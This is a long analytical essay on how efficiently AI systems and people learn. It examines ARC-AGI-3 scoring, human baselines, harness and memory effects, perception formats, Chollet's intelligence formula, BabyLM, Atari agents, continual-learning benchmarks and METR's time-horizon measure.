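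The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A game can meet this standard even if most people couldn't solve it. If ten testers each had a 20% chance of solving a game, as in the earlier puzzle example, it would meet the standard about 62% of the time.

In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. People who don't finish still get credit for the levels they complete. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because its own models were doing badly, but 48% is plausible given how many people didn't finish.

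The human baseline is harder to match than the average tester. At launch, it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize switched to the median player on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), after finding that luck affected the old baseline. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could put the lowest possible number of moves out of reach. ARC Prize also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer rule out a perfect score. Together the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

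The median covers only the people who completed the level. In the game sp80, 2 of 12 players finished the last level, so the slower of those two sets the baseline. Different people can also set the baseline on different levels. Hardly any tester would have scored 100%, because that requires completing every level of every game and being about as efficient overall in each game as typical successful players. An agent can still make up for a slow level with faster ones in the same game.

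momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, calls the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that was bound to produce it. There is something to this. ARC Prize dropped games that people couldn't solve and then defined the baseline from those who succeeded. But the scoring can't account for the whole gap. An agent that scores 0.5% with squaring could have scored at most about 7% without it (√0.005 ≈ 0.07). A fairer headline in March would have been that the average tester scored about 48% and the best model less than 1%. These figures come from different sets of games, but differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

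momom2 also objects that the measure hides superhuman performance, and this is right. Because of the cap, an agent that needs half as many actions as the baseline gets the same level score as one that needs 7% fewer.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

ARC Prize divides the 135 games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, and these games could leak because the models run on their developers' servers. It keeps the remaining 55 fully private for a competition. The table lists the public and semi-private results separately.

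| System | Semi-private games | Public games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | 7.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with better memory | – | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, official harness | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | – |
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | – | 48% |

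Comparing scores on the public games with scores on the semi-private games can produce the wrong ranking. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7%, slightly ahead of Sol.

*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's paper, describes the public games as the easier set, but the organization's current testing policy describes them as the harder one. Sol and Opus 5 both did better on the public games. This is consistent with the paper, but it would also be expected if the models had seen public games in training.

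The earliest models often identified what an action did but failed to learn the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models that scored below 1%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves how to rotate a bucket and how to pour paint, but never worked out that it should combine the two to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for the Atari game Breakout. Opus also won the first level of another game in 37 moves with a false theory of what clicking did. The level was forgiving enough for the theory to work, but Opus kept using it on level 2 and failed. People make this mistake too, but they would usually have to drop the theory to finish the game.

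GPT-6 Astra played very differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned next. At its highest effort setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

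Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Action efficiency was chosen deliberately as the measure, and it makes sense for a robot that could break something with every mistake, but someone paying for the computing would rank Astra quite differently.

The private games offer some protection against memorisation because the designers made them different from the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' private code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. There is no comparable evidence about Astra, but outsiders can't inspect its training data.

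### Whether memory is part of the agent

After each move, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. Before each move, Sol had to work out the game again from what was left. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction, which replaces old history with a summary when space runs out. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of the original amount.

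ARC Prize had good reasons to use a plain harness, the software around a model. Engineers can build much of their own understanding into a harness, so the score partly measures that understanding. Before release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game the researchers hadn't seen, but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such improvements don't carry over reliably to new games. It also argued that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help with each new task.

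OpenAI replied that retained reasoning and compaction are ordinary settings in its products, and that it trains its models to work with them. Nobody had designed them for these games. Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers publish the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that test conditions would then differ somewhat between companies.

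ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory features. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with extra reasoning turned off. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between the harnesses is too consistent across settings to be luck.

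OpenAI has the stronger argument when models are compared with people. The human testers could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next, and they would presumably have played much worse if they had to start again from a few notes each time. If the company trains a model to use a form of memory that works on any task, that memory seems as much a part of the agent as a tester's memory is part of her. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models with one another, because it gives them all the same interface.

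ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In one game, it wrote separate programs to solve the maze, fight guards and predict patrols. The human testers had no computer to program and no notepad, so ARC Prize is right to treat the model's performance with tools as a separate condition.

Chollet's rule will be hard to apply in borderline cases. A developer could use games like these to improve a general memory feature, and outsiders would see only that the feature is available to every customer. The best check is to test the same system, unchanged, on tasks that look nothing like the benchmark.

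### Whether the models could see the games

People see each screen as a picture, whereas the official harness gives it to a model as 4,096 numbers. If the model has trouble reading the screen in this format, a low score may reflect poor perception and is weak evidence of whether the model can explore or plan. ARC Prize argues that the format isn't limiting, because the Duke harness scored 97.1% on one game with it. That result shows that a model can get what it needs from the numbers in at least one game, though a picture might still have helped.

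*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception is the main obstacle. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in different forms. With the level as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. With a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code, it finished in 6. The human baseline is about 10. This was a single trial on a single level, so it shows that the format can matter, but not how often.

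Banwait then wrote a program that describes each screen to the model, separating measured facts from guesses. For example, it might list as a fact that the block can reach the plus sign in six steps, and as a guess that the yellow bar counts moves. This description scored 25 on a 28-point list of things a player should understand about the opening screen, compared with 3 for his earlier text version. But he tested only two games, and the grading wasn't blind.

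His results on 23 other games are more informative. The program reconstructed every screen perfectly, but its guesses about what things were for were mostly wrong. It identified the object the player controls in only 6 of 14 games and fully predicted what the controls would do in just 1 of 16. So a player that sees the screen perfectly still has most of the game to figure out, and has to do that by pressing something and watching what happens.

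Banwait's own full runs also weaken his claim. His agent scored 63.5% on the public games with the descriptions and 59.4% without them. He attributes most of the lost points to misperception, but his category includes false beliefs about what an object does, which could equally count as failures of modelling. On the hidden competition games, the agent's score rose from 10.98% to 16.53% when he added the full descriptions, but he changed its memory at the same time.

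In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a better test. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the public games and improved the model's harness one step at a time.

| Set-up (each row adds to the one above) | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with numbers | 13.3% |
| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.3% |
| More moves and more time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.8% |
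| Two files for the model's notes | 70.1% |
| Every past picture saved, with a tool for looking at them again | 94.1% |
| A tool for reading exact pixel colours | 99.0% |

Pictures alone added 34 points, but some of that gain might come from better memory and not from better sight, which would weaken its support for Banwait. When Han and colleagues put the numbers back into the complete harness, the model needed more moves and more than twice as much processing, but its score stayed about the same. One likely reason the numbers hurt more without the complete harness is that a screen written as numbers takes up about 13 times as much of the model's limited working space as a picture of it. With a poor memory system, the numbers may push out the record of earlier moves.

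ARC Prize stops an agent after it takes five times as many actions on a level as a human. It expects this to have a negligible effect, since such slow play earns at most 4% for the level. But an agent that can't finish one level within the limit never reaches the next, where it might do better. In the table, more moves and time added about four points.

Perception still matters when the picture is hard to read. Han and colleagues redrew the same games in 3D, and their agent's score fell to 84%. The agent used 20,640 actions, more than the human baseline of 17,135 for the flat versions. They didn't test people on the 3D versions, and people might have needed more actions there too.

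An agent with good perception and memory still needs to check its beliefs. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program. The harness compares the program's predictions with every past move, and it stops a plan as soon as something unexpected happens. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with this harness and 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness.

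Zeng and colleagues also removed one part of the agent at a time, using an older model on the ten hardest games. The score fell most, from 72.9% to 52.4%, when plans no longer stopped at a surprise. In ls20, for example, the agent assumed that it could refuel at the same point twice. When a prediction error first suggested that this was wrong, the agent failed to use it and carried on for 42 moves until it ran out of energy.

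ARC Prize is right that models can solve these games from numbers, but the format clearly affected the scores of models with weak memory. These experiments also share the weakness of using the public games. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their models came out after those games and may have trained on them.

### How people and models explore

Scores and moves don't show what a player was thinking. Someone who pushes the same block five times might be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or clinging to a mistake. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to talk while they played the public games. They analysed 144 completed games by 64 people and compared them with 119 completed games by models in three harnesses, including Han's and Zeng's.

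People and models had a lot in common. About a quarter of the human runs and a fifth of the model runs included a comparison with something familiar. One player, for example, thought an object was a pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and gave up the idea. Models were somewhat more likely to guess a rule before they saw it in action, doing so for 7% to 11% of rules, compared with 4% for people.

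People explored something unfamiliar without a particular hypothesis in 41% of the actions they took to gain information, compared with 11% for models. Both groups used about half of these actions to test a hypothesis. The difference in exploration is probably smaller than it looks, because 36% of the models' actions were classified as having mixed purposes, and some of those may have included the same kind of exploration. Hardly any human actions fell into that category.

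People also managed with less precise ideas of the rules. Half of the human runs included an incomplete description of a rule, compared with 14% of the model runs. One player noticed that an enemy followed her path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it would be. A model described a similar enemy by listing the five rows it visited and calculating that it returned every eight moves. Precision is an advantage in a small game with fixed rules, but in a kitchen it is usually enough to know that the stove runs hot, without knowing exactly how hot.

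Liu and colleagues recorded 15 false conclusions about rules in the human runs and 593 in the model runs. These counts are hard to compare because the harnesses prompt models to write down what they believe, which makes their mistakes easy to find, whereas a person may hold a false belief and never mention it. The correction rates are easier to compare, and they were similar. People later corrected 11 of their 15 false conclusions (73%), and models corrected 451 of 593 (76%).

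The comparison has other limits. It covers only games that the player completed, so it can't show how people get stuck, as they did in most of ARC Prize's own tests. Participants had to finish a practice game first, and the researchers told them that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much of the labelling. The researchers checked samples by hand and found few errors. But the samples were small, with only 30 checks of the labels for an action's purpose.

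### Other games

If agents have become good at exploring and learning in general, they should do well in games that ARC Prize didn't design. *AI GameStore* (2026) is one test of this. It gives the agent a description of each game and its controls, so the agent has less to discover than in *ARC-AGI-3*, but it still has to learn how the game behaves. Each game keeps its own scoring method, and the benchmark converts the results so that the median human gets 100.

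GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the human median when Han and colleagues ran it on the ten public games with their harness. They had changed the harness only slightly, which is some evidence that it works beyond ARC Prize's grids. The total is a geometric mean over the ten games, so the agent may not have beaten the median player in every game.

Zeng and colleagues tested their harness on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules and few lives. The screen is only a short string of symbols, so perception can't be the main difficulty. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Zeng's, so the harness evidently still makes a large difference when there is little to see. At maximum effort, Astra won 19 games even with the basic harness.

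### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's result makes it AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Every *ARC-AGI-3* game is also turn-based, because the designers wanted to test reasoning and not reflexes. An agent could think about one move in ls20 for an hour and the block would not move, so the games don't test whether an agent can act in time, as the cook must before the onions burn.

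The games make almost no physical demands either. A key press always has the effect set by the game's rules, whereas a wet pan can slide out of the hand. Even with these simple controls, Liu and colleagues recorded 136 slips by their human players, such as clicking just outside a button, and only seven by the models. In a real kitchen, the physical side of the task would presumably favour people.

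The games also include no other people. Some contain enemies or moving guards, but these follow fixed rules and don't have opinions, misunderstand anyone or change their minds. The new employee in her first week could ask a colleague which department handled the form, but she also had to notice if the colleague was busy or didn't know.

Finally, each level has a definite goal that someone else has chosen. The player has to discover it, which is harder than following an instruction, but learns that a guess was correct when the next level begins. A cook who has run out of garlic has to decide for herself whether to go to the shop or make something simpler, and she gets no such signal of whether she chose well.

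## How much experience people and machines need to learn, and what they retain

*ARC-AGI-3* counts the moves a player makes in a new game, but not what the player learned beforehand. That earlier learning includes a person's childhood experience of handling objects and what a language model learned from its training text. Whether a machine learns as efficiently as a person depends on how much of this earlier learning we count. An employer will also want to know whether the machine still remembers what it learned a week later.

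### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with practice data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. When each task has a fixed level of skill that counts as solving it, his formula is:

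I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum (Σ) covers only the courses that bring the system up to θ, so a system that often fails to learn the task scores lower.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has before training starts.
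- E is experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives during training.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing if you have only the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Chollet measures priors (P), experience (E) and generalization difficulty (GD) relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P and GD lie between 0 and 1. E can exceed 1 because information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. If the test only repeats the training, GD is 0 and the system gets no credit.

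Suppose three systems learn the same card game until each wins half its games. For simplicity, ω and θ are 1, every course of training succeeds, and GD is 0.3 for all three.

| System | Priors | Experience | Intelligence on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.30 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25 |

A benchmark that counted wins would rate A, B and C as equal. On Chollet's measure, A is twice as intelligent as B, which needed more than twice as much experience as A. C needed the least experience but ranks below A because it started with more of the solution. In practice, C's head start would probably also reduce its generalization difficulty, which would lower its score further.

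Nobody can apply the formula exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet advises comparing systems with similar priors on a fixed set of tasks, at a fixed level of skill, to see which needs the least experience. Researchers usually measure experience in hours or words, which only roughly approximates E because many of those hours and words contain nothing new.

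*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all we mean by the word. That seems right, because someone who learns slowly may still make excellent use of what she knows.

### Learning a language from 100 million words

Children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. It estimates that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) estimates that current models are trained on trillions of words. Ten trillion would be 100,000 times the child's 100 million.

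Competitors in BabyLM train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The table shows results from the third round, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The scores combine language tests with measures of how closely a model resembles people, such as whether readers slow down at words the model rates as unlikely.

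| Track | Best new model | Best existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 100 million words | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| Text, 10 million words | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| Text and pictures | 19.9 | 31.1 |
| Text and feedback from a larger model | 37.6 | 37.3 |

No new model trained on 100 million words of text beat the previous year's winning design. Children also see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, but giving models pictures or feedback hasn't closed the gap between them and children. Only one model entered the picture track, so its result is weak evidence about the value of pictures. The feedback track also gives the machine an advantage, because the word limit doesn't count the text used to train the larger model that provides the feedback.

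*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round of BabyLM, with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in this track on 6 May was 80.75%. The score is from BLiMP, a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two similar ones, so guessing would score 50%.

Models seem able to learn grammar from about as much text as a person encounters. Some of the 2025 models did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but Charpentier and colleagues found that they still fell short of people on GLUE, a broader set of language tests. Wilcox (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the first round, and adds that the models don't yet learn grammar the way a human mind plausibly would.

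The small models also couldn't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions. Charpentier and colleagues cite research suggesting that the mechanism for this appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One benefit of all that extra text is therefore that the model can learn quickly afterwards, an ability children acquire from far fewer words.

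### Atari after fifteen minutes and after 920 hours

Video games allow a closer comparison, because a person and a program can both start the same game as beginners. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited 127 online workers to each play one of four Atari games they hadn't played before. The workers knew which keys they could use and had to figure out the rest. The program was an improved version of DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, scored after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play.

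People beat the program's score after 115 hours within a few minutes in all four games. They also beat its score after 920 hours in two games, but the program ended up better in the other two. People reached the level of DeepMind's professional games tester within 15 minutes in three games.

The human curves look slightly too good because they show each player's best score so far, whereas the tester's score is an average. Tsividis and colleagues also call the comparison with the program's early scores unfair, since people start with a working visual system and the program has to learn to see. Neither point comes close to explaining why the program needs days of experience when people need minutes.

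In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and three colleagues used one of the games as an example: Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo before freezing. They argued that people learn such games quickly because they build a causal model, an understanding of what each thing in the game does and what makes events happen. A player with a causal model can take on a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, without practising again, whereas a program that has learned only which moves tend to earn points would need more training.

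They also argued that people build these models on an early understanding of physical objects and of what other people want. With this understanding, someone watching an expert can infer the expert's goal instead of just copying her movements.

Tsividis and colleagues tested what helps people learn the video game Frostbite. Beginners averaged 356 points in their first game, compared with 1,144 for those who had watched someone else play for 86 seconds and 1,848 for those who had read the manual. Blurring the birds and fish made no significant difference, so players apparently gained little from knowing about real birds and fish. The manual gave players no moves to copy, which supports the idea that they used it to build a model of the game.

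People learn much faster when they can use general knowledge about how things behave. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) redesigned a game so that players could no longer rely on assumptions such as "things that look alike behave alike". People could still learn the game, but the time they needed rose from about 2 minutes to over 20.

Since 2017, the gap between the hours of practice that people and machines need has narrowed greatly. The Atari 100k benchmark gives agents 400,000 frames of each of 26 games (*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, 2025), which is just under two hours of play, about as long as DeepMind's tester practised. Many of the best agents learn to predict the results of their actions, then practise on those predictions. This ability to predict is a limited version of the causal model that Lake and colleagues had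 in mind.

The TWISTER agent, from *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), has a mean score of 162% of the human score but a median of only 77%. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% and a median of 71%. Huge scores in a few games raise the means, but both agents still score below the human in more than half of the games.

Most of them also still struggle to explore. In Freeway, a player scores only by crossing a busy road, and random button presses almost never achieve this. Four of the six agents that *DyMoDreamer* lists scored 0, compared with 30 for the person. DyMoDreamer itself scored 6.4, and only with a special setting that kept it trying random moves. The exception was an agent called DIAMOND, which scored 33.

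Flexibility has also improved, but in language models, which can read a manual or accept a new goal halfway through a game. GPT-6 Astra usually needs fewer moves than people on *ARC-AGI-3*. However, these models are first trained on trillions of words, whereas the Atari agents start with almost nothing. Machines now have versions of both abilities that impressed Lake and colleagues, though no single machine has both unless we ignore its pretraining.

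### What to charge to each side

People who defend the machines reply that a baby doesn't start from nothing either. Chollet agrees that evolution gave people some innate knowledge, such as the basic assumptions about objects and goals that *ARC-AGI-3* relies on. But he argues that evolution can't have encoded much in our genes, because it transfers information slowly and can only record what stays the same for a very long time.

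A rough calculation shows that whether a child learns from far less data than a language model depends on what is counted. At about 6 bytes per word, a child's 100 million words come to 0.6 gigabytes and a model's ten trillion to 60 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 0.75 gigabytes. If we assume for simplicity that a child's eyes supply one megabyte of information per second, four years of waking life add about 58 terabytes.

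| What we count | Person | Machine | Ratio of machine to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.6 GB | 60 TB | 100,000 |
| Words and genes | 1.35 GB | 60 TB | 44,000 |
| Words, genes and sight | 58 TB | 60 TB | About 1 |
| Only the new task | Minutes or hours | One session | Depends on the task |

Including genetic information in the human total hardly changes the result, but including what people have seen nearly eliminates the gap with machines. The totals for human vision and internet text are both inflated, because most of what a child sees repeats what she saw a second earlier, and internet text is repetitive too. Chollet's formula would discount the repetition once the learner had absorbed it, but nobody knows how much would be left in either total.

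A comparison that counts all of evolution as part of the experience people need to learn should, to be consistent, count it for the machine too, because evolution also produced the machine's engineers and everyone who wrote its training data. That experience, which includes the life of every ancestor, would far exceed any training run.

Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together, so pretraining still counts against a machine when it is called "the machine's evolution" and treated as a prior. But the measure of priors includes only the useful information a system ends up with, while the measure of experience also includes the repetition it needed to get there. Treating pretraining as a prior therefore leaves out how slowly the machine learned.

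Chollet also recommends excluding systems with more built-in knowledge than people are born with from tests that assume only innate knowledge. A model trained on the internet seems to have too much knowledge for such a test. Any adult does too, to a lesser extent, which is why he wants the tasks to avoid language and other learned conventions.

The economic case for ignoring pretraining is stronger. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, sets it out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The argument is that models may be a million times less efficient than people during training, but developers train a model once and use it in billions of conversations, whereas a childhood prepares only one person. Ten trillion words of training spread over ten billion conversations is only 1,000 words per conversation.

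An employer can reasonably leave out pretraining, which someone else has already done, and count only how much practice the model needs on her own tasks. Someone who wants to know how intelligent the system is, or how well it would perform in a field with little data, should count the pretraining too. Some subjects, such as how one small firm handles its refunds, have far less text than the ten trillion words a model might be pretrained on.

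### Context, notes and weights

The new employee who sent a form to the wrong department remembered the correction on Friday. A language model can keep such a correction in three places. During a conversation, the correction stays in the context, which is the material the model can currently read, and it disappears when the conversation ends. The harness can save it as a note and show it to the model next time. Developers can also train the model further, which changes its parameters, also called weights.

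*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes the notes and weights with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the stored notes and other saved information, e is the new experience, and U is the rule for updating. Most AI agents keep θ fixed, so only s changes. They are roughly the reverse of H.M., the patient who got better at tracing a star in a mirror but couldn't remember having practised. An agent with notes has a record of its practice, but its underlying model hasn't changed.

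Changing the weights is risky because every skill shares them. Suppose a tiny network estimates cooking times by adding one weight for pasta and another for sauce. It learns that pasta with sauce takes 10 minutes and settles on 5 for each. Then it trains on plain pasta, which takes 8 minutes. Only the pasta weight affects that estimate, so training raises that weight from 5 to 8, and the estimate for pasta with sauce rises to 13. Weights of 8 and 2 would get both dishes right, but training on plain pasta alone doesn't change the sauce weight.

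Researchers first described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which would lead the small network to 8 and 2. Others are to protect the weights that matter most for old skills, or to freeze the original network and train a small addition.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain seems to avoid the problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. This account fits the case of H.M., whose surgeons had removed most of his hippocampus on both sides.

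Forgetting in machine learning is not always as sudden, complete and inevitable as Transformer describes it in language models. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance. The factory introduced 25 product configurations over five years and couldn't keep all its old data. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on new data. However, these models do a much narrower job than language models, so they have far fewer old skills that new training could damage.

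### Tests of learning from one task to the next

Many memory tests, such as LoCoMo, check whether a system can recall something from a long conversation. But a cook can remember that the stove runs hot and still burn the onions, so newer tests check whether experience improves later work.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a series of related problems in each of six fields. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading labels. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars, and nobody tells the agent which. It scores higher if it uses fewer searches, so its score should rise as it learns how the database works. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

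To separate learning from existing ability, they run the same system again without any memory of earlier problems, then calculate:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 20 out of 100 without memory and 40 with it has gained 20 of a possible 80 points, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in context, had a gain of 25.4%. With a notepad instead of the full history, the same model gained 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system gained only 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Agents often stuck with early mistakes about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

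*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The model's weights stay frozen, but the agent keeps its notes. Even with feedback and a second attempt at each assignment, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

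These scores are weaker evidence about learning than they look. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reaches. It would complete all five assignments in about 24% of tasks (0.75⁵) and pass about 46% of all assignments, because each failure locks the ones that follow. Both figures are close to the best system's. Later assignments may be harder, so an agent could be learning even if its pass rate stays steady, but only comparing its results with and without its notes would show this.

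*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares how agents perform on five series of 100 tasks, when they can write reusable skills for themselves, with how they perform on the same tasks run separately. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) similarly measures how an agent's earlier machine-learning research projects affect its later ones.

### Whether long memory is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories, and several prominent researchers think this is the main ability AI still lacks. According to Transformer, Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued that AI stops learning once companies deploy it. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports that they want to combine learning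 from observation with learning from action, as infants do, and add a third system that switches between them.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied in 2025 that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. One possible solution would leave the model's weights unchanged. Though he doesn't hold this view, Patel describes the argument that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model could keep six months of work in its context.

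Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words a day at work would take in about 2.6 million words in six months, which might fit in a model's context. Video of what she sees over the same period would take up far more space.

The 2026 tests partly support this view. Keeping the full history worked better than taking notes in *Continual Learning Bench*, and better memory helped a great deal on *ARC-AGI-3*. But the agents that kept false beliefs about the database had the correct information in front of them, so a longer context alone wouldn't have helped. This failure may be specific to certain models. Asawa and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced, and neither their results nor those of *Continual Learning Exam* cover GPT-6 Astra.

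Patel expects on-the-job learning to matter mainly because developers can't have models practice every job in advance. They can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem, but an online shop will block a thousand copies trying to check out. When a task is hard to repeat, a system has to learn from the few attempts it gets. Companies currently make little use of the experience their models gain on the job.

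Whether a written note is enough probably depends on the lesson. A note can record which department handles a form. It is much harder to write down how onions smell just before they burn, and a cook learns that through practice, which changes her brain. A long record of past attempts might teach a machine this kind of lesson, but the 2026 tests provide little evidence either way because many of their lessons, such as which prices are in cents, fit in a sentence.

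## From success on short tasks to completing whole jobs

An agent that remembers every lesson can still fail at a long job because of one small mistake. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent and the agent repairs none of them, it completes the job 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and it completes the job 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). The agent would score 99% with or without this ability on a benchmark that tests single steps and gives no chance to go back.

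The calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely. Without that assumption, 99% accuracy per step is compatible with almost any job completion rate. One agent might misread the instructions on one job in a hundred, get every step of that job wrong, and make no mistakes on the others. It would get 99% of steps right and complete 99% of its jobs. Another agent might make exactly one mistake in every job, at a random step. It would also get 99% of steps right but would never complete a job.

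Agents also catch some kinds of mistakes more often than others. When a program crashes, the agent sees an error message and can often fix the problem quickly. When the agent has misunderstood what the customer wanted, there may be no sign of trouble until the customer sees the finished work. A high repair rate for crashes is therefore weak evidence that the agent will notice a misunderstanding.

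### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the organisation that tests AI agents, measures tasks by their length instead of their number of steps. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

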